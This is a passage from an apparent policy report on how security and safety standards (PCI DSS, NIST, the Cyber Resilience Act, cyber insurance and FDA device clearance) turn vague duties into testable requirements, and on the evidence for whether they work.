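In the early 2000s a level 2 evaluation cost roughly $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months. Level 4, which companies often chose for operating systems, cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Laboratories told GAO that companies spent an average of six more months preparing documents before testing could begin. A certificate covered one version of a product, so an upgrade needed a new evaluation or at least a review of the changes. Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) reports that Daniel Kent, an engineering director at the network-equipment maker Cisco, said products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Of the 18 federal agencies in GAO's survey that had bought evaluated products, ten complained that the list lacked the latest versions.

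The evaluations found flaws in nearly every product, and officials estimated that each evaluation led to two or three fixes. But a company could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it. Nobody knew the total effect, because confidentiality agreements between laboratories and companies kept officials from collecting the results. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the evaluation was no worse than any other inspection but was "not cost-effective". Anderson and Fuloria warn more generally in *Certification and Evaluation* that certification can easily turn into "security theatre".

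In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial software. Lipner says that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". That is an industry insider's judgement, not the result of a controlled study, but the scheme's managers later reached a similar view. In 2014 the American branch announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. It said it would run narrow tests of specific features instead.

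Lipner gives the Orange Book some credit for making C2 features standard in commercial products, though companies might have added them anyway. The Orange Book also kept researchers and engineers working for years on secrecy labels that few customers wanted. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, an overview of the project that Baker contributed to, reports that the project's experts agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book's early design choices were based on the needs of a 1970s military computer room.

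### PCI DSS, a standard with pass marks

In 2004, the major card companies first published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies impose it by contract on banks, and the banks impose it on shops and payment processors. A business that doesn't comply can face charges from its bank and may lose the right to take cards.

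The standard is much more specific than an open-ended duty. Requirement 11.3.2, for example, addresses known software flaws that an attacker can reach from the internet.

- The safeguard is an external scan for such flaws at least once every three months, by a scanning company that the standard's governing council has approved.
- The pass mark comes from a public scoring system that rates flaws from 0 to 10. In general, any flaw that scores 4.0 or more fails the scan.
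- The business must fix the flaws and scan again until it passes.
- The assessor's test procedure is to read the past 12 months of scan reports, check the dates, confirm that an approved company did the work, and verify that the flaws are gone.

The FTC's order against Illuminate also requires regular scans but sets no equivalent score.

Large merchants generally need a formal assessment, often by an outside firm that the council has qualified. Most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. A business that uses an assessor usually chooses and pays them, which gives the assessor a commercial reason not to be the strictest in the market.

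Several companies suffered large breaches after passing security assessments. Heartland Payment Systems passed in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that intruders had been collecting card data from its network. The theft eventually involved about 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began copying 40 million card numbers from its tills. Heartland's chief executive blamed the assessors for giving false comfort. Visa replied that no breached company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach, and removed Heartland from its list of compliant processors.

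An assessment covers only a sample of a company's systems on particular days, and a company can pass in April and misconfigure a server in May. But investigators who search a breached network with hindsight will nearly always find some lapse, and if any lapse counts as non-compliance, almost no breach can count against the standard. Visa's reply is therefore weak evidence that the assessments predict which companies are safe, which is what a bank needs to know when deciding whether to trust a merchant.

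### Guides without a pass mark

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as a voluntary guide. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that it and similar frameworks amount to five steps: work out what matters most, protect it, detect intruders who get in, limit the damage, and recover. A 2024 revision of the NIST framework added a sixth function, which covers how management governs the effort.

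The framework lists desirable results and lets the user choose how to achieve them. One entry reads "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated". A four-digit code and a physical security key could both satisfy it. The CIS Controls, a list of 18 groups of safeguards from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, include more specific measures, such as multifactor authentication on internet-facing applications. They also divide the safeguards into three tiers, so that a small firm can start with the 56 most basic ones.

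The documents differ on how quickly to install security updates. PCI DSS gives companies one month to install a fix for a critical flaw. The CIS Controls recommend updating at least monthly. Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic security, allows 14 days for serious flaws, and NIST's framework sets no deadline.

American states have nonetheless given these guides legal force. In 2018 Ohio created a safe harbour for companies whose written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, discusses the law as one of several ways in which legislators have leaned on NIST. It works like this:

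1. Customers sue after a breach and claim that the company was negligent.
2. The company raises the safe harbour as a defence and must prove that it qualifies.
3. It shows that its programme follows NIST's framework, the CIS Controls or another listed document, and that the programme suits its size, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.
4. If the court agrees, the negligence claim fails.

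The defence doesn't cover claims for breach of contract, and no company has to adopt a framework. If NIST revises its document, companies have a year to comply with the new version, so Ohio's legislators don't need to amend the law each time.

Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut passed one the same year, but it only protects companies from punitive damages, the extra sums courts award as punishment. Texas's 2025 law, which covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees, also blocks only punitive damages, and its requirements depend on company size. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need little more than a password policy and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need the basic tier of the CIS Controls, and larger ones need a full framework.

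Choi quotes the law professor William McGeveran, who thinks the overlap between NIST's framework and industry standards shows a "broad consensus" about the core of the duty to protect data. But it is easier to agree on which topics a security programme should cover than on how much it should do about each. In a case under the Ohio law, the two sides' experts could still disagree about whether a programme "reasonably conforms" to NIST's framework, much as experts did in the hearing that the Eleventh Circuit imagined in *LabMD*. The law narrows the argument by specifying which document the experts should discuss. A court could settle the argument more easily with the CIS Controls, because at least some of the entries have a yes-or-no answer.

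### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes security a condition of selling a product. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from connected toys to password managers. Its leading requirement is that manufacturers ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which is as open-ended as "reasonable security". Other requirements are more concrete, such as a ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws.

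European standards bodies are supposed to turn these requirements into tests. The Commission has asked them for about 41 standards, 15 that apply across all products and 26 that each cover one type of product, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today*. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. For some "important" products, including password managers and routers, the manufacturer can also avoid an outside assessment.

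The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or a severe incident affects its security. An official can check that deadline without a technical standard. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026. It is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects enforcement authorities to rely on it.

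The standards are running late. *ETSI Opened the Public Enquiry on 17 Draft CRA Product Standards* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) reports that ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, opened 17 draft product standards to public comment on 13 August 2026. Some comment periods ran into November. On 17 August, the EU's Official Journal still listed no standard under the Act, and a standard creates no presumption of conformity until it is listed there. In July the Commission had proposed extending the standards bodies' 2026 deadlines by two months, but cyberresilienceact.eu notes that companies' own deadlines would stay the same.

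The general standards on product security come last and leave the least time to prepare. According to CRA Guide, a website for manufacturers, they are due by 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. A company can't redesign a router in six weeks, so manufacturers will have to work from drafts or existing standards and hope that the final text is similar.

### How the four compare

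The table puts the five questions from the first section to each attempt.

| Question | Orange Book and Common Criteria | PCI DSS | NIST framework and CIS Controls | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Loosely; it checks listed features or the company's own claims | Yes, to theft of card data | Yes in aim, but NIST's entries are broad | Yes in aim; the detail depends on the standards |
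| Is there a pass mark in advance? | Yes, but under the Common Criteria the company shapes it | Yes, for many requirements | No overall mark | Only for a few duties so far |
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Yes, with the company's documents and a large budget | Yes, with access to the network | Partly, for the specific CIS safeguards | Not reliably until the standards are final |
| Does failure have a consequence? | Loss of some government sales | Charges, or loss of card payments | Loss of the safe harbour, in some states | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
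| Does anyone revise it? | Yes, but products changed faster | Yes, every few years | Yes; both changed in 2024 | The standards can change without a new law |

PCI DSS is the strongest example overall. The card companies had advantages that a general regulator lacks: they were protecting one kind of data, fraud hurt their own business, and their contracts with banks, and the banks' contracts with shops and processors, already covered the businesses that needed to comply.

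### Did any of it reduce attacks?

A fair test of a security standard would compare breach rates at similar companies with and without it. Famous breaches at certified companies cannot show whether the standard worked, because nobody counts the attacks it prevented. The closest thing to such a comparison comes from Cyber Essentials, a standard the British government launched in 2014.

Cyber Essentials covers five basic controls, including firewalls, secure settings and prompt updates. At the lower of its two levels, a company answers questions about itself and an outside body checks the answers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* explains. At the higher level, an assessor also tests the company's systems. The scheme is meant to stop common internet attacks and does not guarantee protection against skilled spies.

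The debate centres on two insurance figures. The NCSC's 2023 review reported 80 per cent fewer claims from organisations with Cyber Essentials certification than from uncertified ones with the same insurance policy, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). By 2024 the figure was 92 per cent. The NCSC acknowledges that this figure came from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister cited it as proof that "Cyber Essentials is working".

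The figures don't prove that certification prevents claims, because organisations choose whether to certify. Suppose careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 policies each year, careless firms make 25, and the certificate changes nobody's behaviour. If every careful firm certifies and no careless firm does, certified firms will make 92 per cent fewer claims even though the scheme has prevented none. Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in the insurance terms, but the firms may still differ in how careful they are.

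Real firms do not divide so neatly, and the five controls block common attacks, so the certificate probably does some good. The claims data cannot show how much. They also omit breaches that firms never noticed or never claimed for, which may happen when a small firm forgets that it has free insurance.

The government also commissioned an independent evaluation, carried out in 2023. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* summarises the evaluation's finding that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes. Much of the evidence comes from a survey. CyberSmart, which sells certification, reports that 80 per cent of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This is useful evidence of what customers think of the scheme, but a manager who has paid for a certificate cannot see the attacks it prevented and may prefer to believe that the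 money was well spent.

Martin, whose former agency backs the scheme, was more cautious than the minister about cybersecurity in general. He said that measures of what works are "very, very hard to come by" and that company boards rarely get a good answer when they ask how much risk a new safeguard will remove. He still thought widespread use of the five basic steps would reduce harm substantially, but warned that firms can tick a box without asking what it means for their own defences.

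A randomised trial would give a much better answer. The government could offer free certification to a random half of several thousand small firms and then compare breaches in the two halves, keeping firms that ignored the offer in the half that received it. Plenty of firms would be available, since The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024.

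## Did insurers make companies more secure?

Insurers pay part of the bill when a client is hacked, so they have more reason than a standards committee to find out which safeguards work. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. According to Schwarcz and Wolff’s *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), officials hoped companies would improve their security to qualify for cover and lower their premiums, much as people install smoke detectors to get fire insurance. Insurers also had records of past claims, and they could change their requirements every year without waiting for a legislature.

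### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Besides setting prices and conditions, an insurer can inspect a company before or during the policy and reject a claim if the company broke the terms. Most policies also require the company to pay the first part of any loss, so that it still has a reason to be careful.

These tools counter the moral hazard that insurance creates. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who now works for a start-up that insures AI products, offers a model for deciding which effect is larger. In this model, insurance cannot improve on the care companies take if they would already take the right amount without it. Insurance can help when something distorts their decisions, such as overconfidence, the prospect of a government bailout, or too little money to pay for the harm they might cause. In those cases, it reduces harm on balance if the insurer's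 efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard.

Invented figures show how this can go either way. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage to other people. A safeguard that costs $300,000 a year would halve the chance. On average it would prevent $500,000 of damage a year, so it is worth having. But the firm cannot lose more than its $10 million, so the safeguard saves it only $50,000 a year, and it does not buy one. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". Now suppose the firm has insurance for the full $100 million:

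- If the insurer can check for the safeguard, a fair premium falls from $1 million to $500,000 once the firm installs it. The firm spends $300,000 to save $500,000.
- If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same either way. The firm saves nothing by installing the safeguard, and it no longer risks its own $10 million.

The firm would probably not buy this policy voluntarily, because the premium is ten times its own expected loss. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. Trout cites research on environmental damage which found that compulsory cover can improve results.

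Fire insurance is the most encouraging precedent. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged brick construction and better firefighting equipment, and how property insurers later paid for standards and certification of electrical equipment. Insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, and helped found the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, which still publishes the American electrical code. An insurer that covers a whole street has more to gain from making one house fire-resistant than the homeowner does, because the neighbours are safer too. But fire is easier to study than hacking. An inspector can see a brick wall, a laboratory can test the same type of wire repeatedly, and builders who switch to brick do not face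 an opponent looking for a way around it.

### From audits to short questionnaires

The insurer AIG began selling what is usually considered the first cyber policy in April 1997. It covered up to $250,000 in legal costs after a theft of card data. The premium was $2,500 a year, or $1,875 for a website that passed an outside security audit, according to *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025), a report funded by the cyber insurer Coalition. Other insurers adjusted premiums for the particular products their clients used. One charged clients 5 to 15 per cent more if they used Microsoft's Windows NT, because of what it had found in 400 security assessments.

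These insurers inspected carefully but knew little about the risk. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) quotes an AIG executive who said the company had priced online attacks by comparing them with fires and that its estimate of how often they would happen was "a complete guess". In 2000 one insurer estimated that the best companies in the business spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar on helping clients prevent losses.

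The market changed after California passed a law in 2002 that required companies to tell people when their data had been stolen. More than half of US states had similar laws by 2007. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers sold policies to cover the lawsuits. This business was very profitable and attracted many competitors, which made it hard for insurers to be strict with clients. Clients chose insurers with short questionnaires and few requirements, and brokers, who earn a percentage of the premium, had little reason to discourage them.

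Many insurers stopped considering security when they set prices. Researchers examined the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with state regulators, but later accounts of their study differ on how many left security out. Woods and Moore put the share at 45 per cent in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, while Mauro and Grossman's figures imply 65 per cent. In 2015 the head of a small company told a Senate subcommittee that her firm had fully adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but the insurance renewal form had no place to mention it. The premium rose by 12 per cent because the firm's revenue had grown.

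Discounts were also too small to matter much. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price. The underwriters offered discounts for good security overall but could not say how much any one safeguard was worth. Most safeguards cost far more than a company could save on its premium, so discounts mainly rewarded firms for safeguards they already had.

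Card companies had avoided this problem with PCI DSS by agreeing on one standard, so merchants could not switch to a more lenient competitor. Woods and Moore think insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. Trout points out that American insurers are exempt from much of federal competition law, though not from its ban on boycotts.

### The ransomware losses

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money to unlock them. The attacks hit companies of every size, including many that held no card numbers and had little reason to fear a class action. Insurers did not predict the surge in claims in 2019 and 2020. The table shows what four large insurers spent on cyber claims for every $100 of premiums in the United States, using figures Woods and Wolff collected.

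| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | $36 | $55 | $101 | $131 | $48 |
| AXA | $57 | $66 | $98 | $87 | $66 |
| Chubb | $29 | $28 | $61 | $77 | $54 |
| Travelers | $23 | $32 | $86 | $73 | $35 |

Insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums and began asking much harder questions. Mauro and Grossman cite interviews in which insurers and businesses described longer and more technical questionnaires from early 2021, and sometimes site visits for large corporations. A small firm might still answer as few as four questions.

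Insurers increasingly made cover depend on multifactor authentication and endpoint detection, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder. They also wanted evidence of working backups, since a company that can restore its own files has less need to pay a ransom. In a focus group of 12 insurance professionals described in *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020), participants had already said they wanted to know whether clients tested their backups.

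The improvement in 2022 does not prove that these demands worked. If an insurer doubles its prices and its clients suffer the same attacks, its claims halve as a share of premiums. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

### *Travelers v. International Control Services*

A company that gave a wrong answer risked losing its policy, as a dispute in Illinois showed. International Control Services was an electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. Travelers issued it a cyber policy in April 2022, and ransomware attackers struck the next month. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, that is, to treat it as though it had never existed.

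Travelers had issued ICS a policy worth up to $1 million. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) writes that ICS had allegedly stated on its application that it required multifactor authentication for email, remote access to its network, and access to servers and other equipment. Travelers alleged that ICS used it only for its firewall. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers said it would not have issued the policy if it had known this.

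The court never decided whether ICS had given false answers. On 26 August the two sides agreed to rescind the policy, which left ICS with no cover for the attack (Law360, *Travelers Property Casualty Company of America v. International Control Services Inc*, 2022).

The case gave every other applicant a strong reason to read the form carefully. It was much less useful for checking security, because Travelers learned of the alleged gap only after the attack. A company that gives a wrong answer and is never attacked may never learn of its mistake. The threat of such a case also has little effect on a manager who knows that the firewall has multifactor authentication and sincerely ticks "yes" for everything else. Insurers can save money by looking for mistakes on a form after a loss, so Woods and Moore suggest that an outside body should monitor this practice.

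### Did the required safeguards reduce losses?

The most impressive figures on multifactor authentication come from Microsoft, which sells it. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of the activity and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with multifactor authentication and 15,195 on accounts without it. The researchers used random samples of all accounts to estimate how many break-ins the specialists had missed. They concluded that attackers broke into 1.0071 per cent of unprotected accounts and 0.0079 per cent of protected ones, a rate 99.22 per cent lower.

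This result relies heavily on the estimate of missed break-ins. The specialists found about ten times as many break-ins on unprotected accounts as on protected ones, but the final figures imply about 119 times as many. The researchers' other test did not need this estimate. Among accounts whose passwords had leaked, they found 7,861 protected accounts on which attackers had tried the password. Multifactor authentication stopped 98.6 per cent of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for an authentication app. This difference supports the FTC's decision to rule out text messages in its order against Illuminate.

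But an insurer needs to know whether the whole company is safer, and the evidence on that is much weaker. In a 2023 study of 11 safeguards, Marsh, a large insurance broker, compared companies' questionnaire answers with their insurance claims. The table gives six of the results, as reported in the review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) by Woods and Seymour, who are both affiliated with Coalition.

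| Safeguard | How many times less likely to make a claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening (switching off features and connections that computers do not need) | 5.58 |
| Tight control of administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Endpoint monitoring | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multifactor authentication | 1.44 |

Multifactor authentication came last of the 11 safeguards. One likely reason is that companies install it unevenly. A company that protects 990 of its 1,000 accounts can tell its insurer that it uses multifactor authentication, but an attacker can still try the other ten. Large companies may also face attackers skilled enough to get around it. Marsh compared one safeguard at a time, so its figures do not separate the effect of a safeguard from the effects of everything else a careful company does.

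In a study of ransom payments, companies with multifactor authentication paid in 69 per cent of cases, and companies without it in 81 per cent. Multifactor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared in other ways. There was no statistical difference in payment between companies with backups and those without, but companies that were actually able to recover paid in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for the rest. Insurers therefore have good reason to ask whether a client has tested its backups, and not only whether it has any.

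Some insurers also scan their clients' systems from the internet and compare the results with claims. Seymour and Woods (2024), in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*, presented several of these findings to American insurance regulators:

- In Coalition's 2023 data, clients with one unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim. Clients using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.7 times as likely.
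- In Coalition's 2024 data, businesses that left a Windows remote-control feature open to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to claim.
- At-Bay, another insurer that scans its clients, reported in 2024 on two products that let staff connect to the office network from outside. Firms that ran these products themselves were 11 times as likely to claim as firms that used a cloud service or nothing.

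These large differences make technical sense because ransomware gangs search the internet for such weaknesses. But Coalition and At-Bay benefit commercially from showing that scans predict claims. Attackers may also concentrate on a product because it is popular, and companies with old equipment may be careless in other ways. Once the insurers know that a product is risky, they also avoid its users or demand extra protection, so the difference may shrink in later data.

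Across the 18 studies in their review, Woods and Seymour found the most consistent support for hardening and for installing security updates quickly. They concluded that how well a company carries out a safeguard matters more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific safeguards are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. This is surprising from authors linked to an insurer, since hardening and prompt updates are hard to sell as products. Their conclusion also counts against insurers that ask only whether a company has a safeguard.

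None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and the insurers' studies did not test whether buying insurance makes a company more secure. If insurers persuaded companies to install safeguards they would otherwise have skipped, those safeguards probably prevented some attacks, but nobody has measured how many.

### Why two critics think insurers largely failed

Schwarcz and Wolff believe that cyber insurance has done little to improve security. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue that insurers lacked the information they needed to improve it. Companies did not have to report most attacks other than thefts of personal data, and few did so voluntarily. Attackers also changed their methods, so even good records of last year's claims could mislead insurers.

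Insurers made their own data worse. After a breach, they often supply a lawyer to manage the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because customers could use the document in court. This can reduce the cost of a lawsuit, but it keeps the insurer from learning which safeguard would have prevented the attack. As a result, insurers required common measures such as encryption without good evidence about which worked best.

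Questionnaires were the other main source of information, and they missed important details, such as whether a company had encrypted its data badly or forgotten to protect some old accounts. Their wording could also mislead. Participants in Nurse and colleagues' focus group gave the example of a yes-or-no question about whether a company runs penetration tests every quarter. A company that runs them more often may have to answer "no". Because insurers could not measure security well, most based premiums on revenue and industry. This is the second case in the invented example above, where the firm pays the same premium with or without the safeguard.

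Schwarcz and Wolff also worry that one attack could hit a large share of an insurer's clients at once. A fire insurer can spread its policies over many cities, but companies in every city use Windows and Amazon's cloud service. Insurers have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and by excluding some catastrophes, such as attacks by foreign states. They have no financial reason to help prevent the attacks they exclude. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, one insurer refused a claim under a property policy, arguing that the attack was a "hostile or war-like action".

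### The reply from insurers that scan

In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout argues that this account is becoming outdated. Insurers can now scan clients continuously and warn them about new flaws, rather than rely on an annual form. They also broadly agree on requiring multifactor authentication and endpoint detection, which Trout takes as evidence that some safeguards last. Even crude pricing can do some good, in Trout's view, because a company that takes on more risky business pays a higher premium. That may discourage reckless growth, but it doesn't reward a company for fixing a server.

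Woods and Wolff report that one insurer used scanning to warn its clients about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were using, and that its ransomware claims fell by 65 per cent between April and September 2020, a year when other insurers' losses rose sharply. A before-and-after figure from one insurer is not enough to establish how much of the fall was due to the warnings. But scanning addresses the main weakness in the ICS case, because the insurer looks for problems before an attack and tells the client about them.

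An outside scan would probably not have caught the problem at ICS, however, because it cannot show how staff log in to internal servers. It also cannot show whether backups work. Its results can be wrong, too. Some companies set up insecure decoy computers to attract hackers, and a scan may count these as real weaknesses. Cloud companies can fill some of the gaps. Google, for example, lets customers send participating insurers a report that compares the customer's cloud settings with published security benchmarks.

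The table applies the five questions to questionnaires and scans.

| Question | Questionnaire | Outside scan |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Loosely; "yes" can hide large gaps | Yes, for weaknesses that attackers can reach from the internet |
| Is there a pass mark in advance? | For a few safeguards, and it varies by insurer | Each insurer sets its own |
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Only by inspecting the company | Yes, though scoring formulas are often secret |
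| Does failure have a consequence? | A higher price, no policy, or a rejected claim after an attack | A higher price, no policy, or a warning in time to fix the flaw |
| Does anyone revise it? | Usually once a year | Continuously |

Scanning also does nothing about catastrophic attacks that insurers refuse to cover, or for companies that have no insurance. According to figures that Mauro and Grossman cite, about 80 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $10 billion had cyber insurance in 2024, but only 10 per cent of those with revenue below $100 million did. These smaller companies are the least likely to have their own security experts.

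## How does "safe and effective" become a test for a medical device?

A medical-device regulator sees evidence about a product before patients use it and can keep it off the market, whereas insurers usually learned only after an attack how good a client's security was. But the legal duty is no more precise than "reasonable security". American law requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective, whether it is a surgical glove or an artificial heart valve.

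### The American routes to market

In 1976, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to review devices before sale, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had caused serious infections. Under the FDA's regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target patients. Neither definition includes a number, and the amount of evidence a company needs depends mainly on the device's risk class.

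| Class | Example | What the company normally does before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bandages | Registers the device and follows general rules on manufacturing and labelling |
| II | Infusion pumps | Shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market |
| III | Artificial heart valves | Wins full approval with evidence about the device itself, usually including clinical trials |

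The Class II route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company picks an earlier device, known as the predicate, with the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the change in technology raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA then "clears" the device rather than approving it. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. In 1996 the Supreme Court cited estimates that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours on a full approval and about 20 on a 510(k) review. Lower-risk devices that have no predicate can use a separate route called De Novo.

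Many of the tests come from consensus standards. FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) explains that the agency can formally recognise all or part of a standard. A company can then file a declaration of conformity, which states that its device meets every recognised requirement. The company does not have to send the test data, but the FDA can ask for them, and a false declaration is illegal. Conformity usually covers only part of what the company has to prove, because a new device may have hazards that no standards committee has considered.

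The FDA aims to answer requests to recognise a standard within 60 days, according to FDA's *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*. Companies can use a standard once it appears in the agency's database. The FDA also runs a voluntary scheme for accredited testing laboratories, which should give it less reason to question a company's declaration that its device meets a standard.

Recognised standards are voluntary unless the FDA writes them into a regulation. It did so with ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies manage quality. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's manufacturing rules have incorporated most of the standard by reference.

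### Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, national governments authorise "notified bodies", mostly private companies, to audit device manufacturers and review their technical files. A manufacturer with a certificate from a notified body can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU. Most devices need no approval from a central agency. For most of the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer makes its own declaration and needs no notified body.

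The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, much as merchants choose their PCI DSS assessors. The FDA also charges fees, but a company that finds it too strict cannot switch to another US regulator. A stricter European law, the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since May 2021 and requires more clinical evidence and closer government supervision of notified bodies. Many older devices can stay on sale under their old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because the notified bodies could not review them all in time. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the law.

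### An infusion pump, from duty to test

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's body at a set rate, and too much of a powerful painkiller can stop the patient's breathing. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency concluded that better design checks could have prevented many of the injuries, and in 2014 it published detailed guidance on what manufacturers should submit.

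The table follows one hazard, over-delivery, through the seven steps from duty to test. It draws on ICU Medical's Plum Duo, a hospital pump that the FDA (2023) cleared by comparison with the company's earlier Plum 360.

| Step | For the pump |
|---|---|
| Duty | Be as safe and effective as the earlier pump |
| Hazard | The patient gets too much of the drug |
| Safeguard | An accurate pumping mechanism, protection against uncontrolled flow, and a library of drugs set up by the hospital |
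| Test method | Measure how much fluid the pump delivers over time |
| Pass mark | Within 5 per cent of the set rate |
| Evidence | Test results, organised into an argument that the pump is safe |
| Consequence | No clearance if the evidence falls short; a recall if a fault appears later |

The company identifies hazards and chooses safeguards by following ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. The company lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares each risk with a limit it set in advance. If a risk is too high, the company should first try to remove it by changing the design, then add protective features such as alarms, and use written warnings last. It then checks that the safeguards work and keeps updating the analysis after the device is on sale.

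Suppose, to use invented figures, that in 1 of every 100,000 infusions a nurse removes the tubing with the line still open, and gravity empties the bag into the patient. If this seriously injures one patient in ten, the risk is 1 serious injury per million infusions. If the company's limit is 1 per 10 million, it needs another safeguard. An automatic valve that fails 1 time in 1,000 would reduce the risk to 1 per billion.

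ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the company sets its own, as meat plants do under HACCP. For a new product, the figures can be little better than guesses. But the FDA's guidance makes hazards harder to overlook by listing their causes. For over-delivery, these include broken valves, a pump hung too high above the patient, a mechanism out of calibration, and a user accidentally pressing a key twice.

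### What the flow test measures

The usual test for flow accuracy comes from another consensus standard, IEC 60601-2-24. The pump delivers water through a needle into a beaker on a precise balance. Engineers convert the change in weight to volume and find the largest errors over periods of different lengths. They plot these errors on a "trumpet curve", which narrows as the periods get longer because brief errors average out.

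*Low-cost, low-power, clockwork syringe pump* compared a home-made pump with a commercial insulin pump over 24 hours. The commercial pump delivered 7.8 per cent too much in its worst 15 minutes, but at most 0.7 per cent too much over 15 and a half hours. With a limit of 5 per cent, it would fail over 15 minutes but pass over 15 and a half hours, so a pass mark has to specify the period as well as the percentage.

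The relevant period depends on the drug. A patient may react within minutes to a change in the delivery of a fast-acting heart drug, while the same variation evens out with an antibiotic that stays in the body for hours. The standard's curve does not relate variation to the drug being delivered, and Citeline's *Infusion Pump Testing Takes Center Stage In TIR Guidance From AAMI* quotes a complaint that "nobody knows how to apply that to clinical use". A newer method, AAMI TIR101, relates short-term variation to how long drugs last in the body and measures the delay before a pump starts delivering properly.

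MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-2-24 Infusion pumps* points out that the international standard requires a performance test at 25 millilitres an hour but none at a pump's maximum rate, which may be 1,000. The FDA's guidance covers this gap by asking for tests at the pump's operating limits. Measurements taken too far apart can also hide uneven flow. A French study of pumps for mountain rescue teams weighed the fluid every five minutes and found no significant difference in average flow between lightweight and standard models. A continuous measurement showed that the light pumps delivered the drug in spurts, according to the review *Precision and reliability study of hospital infusion pumps*.

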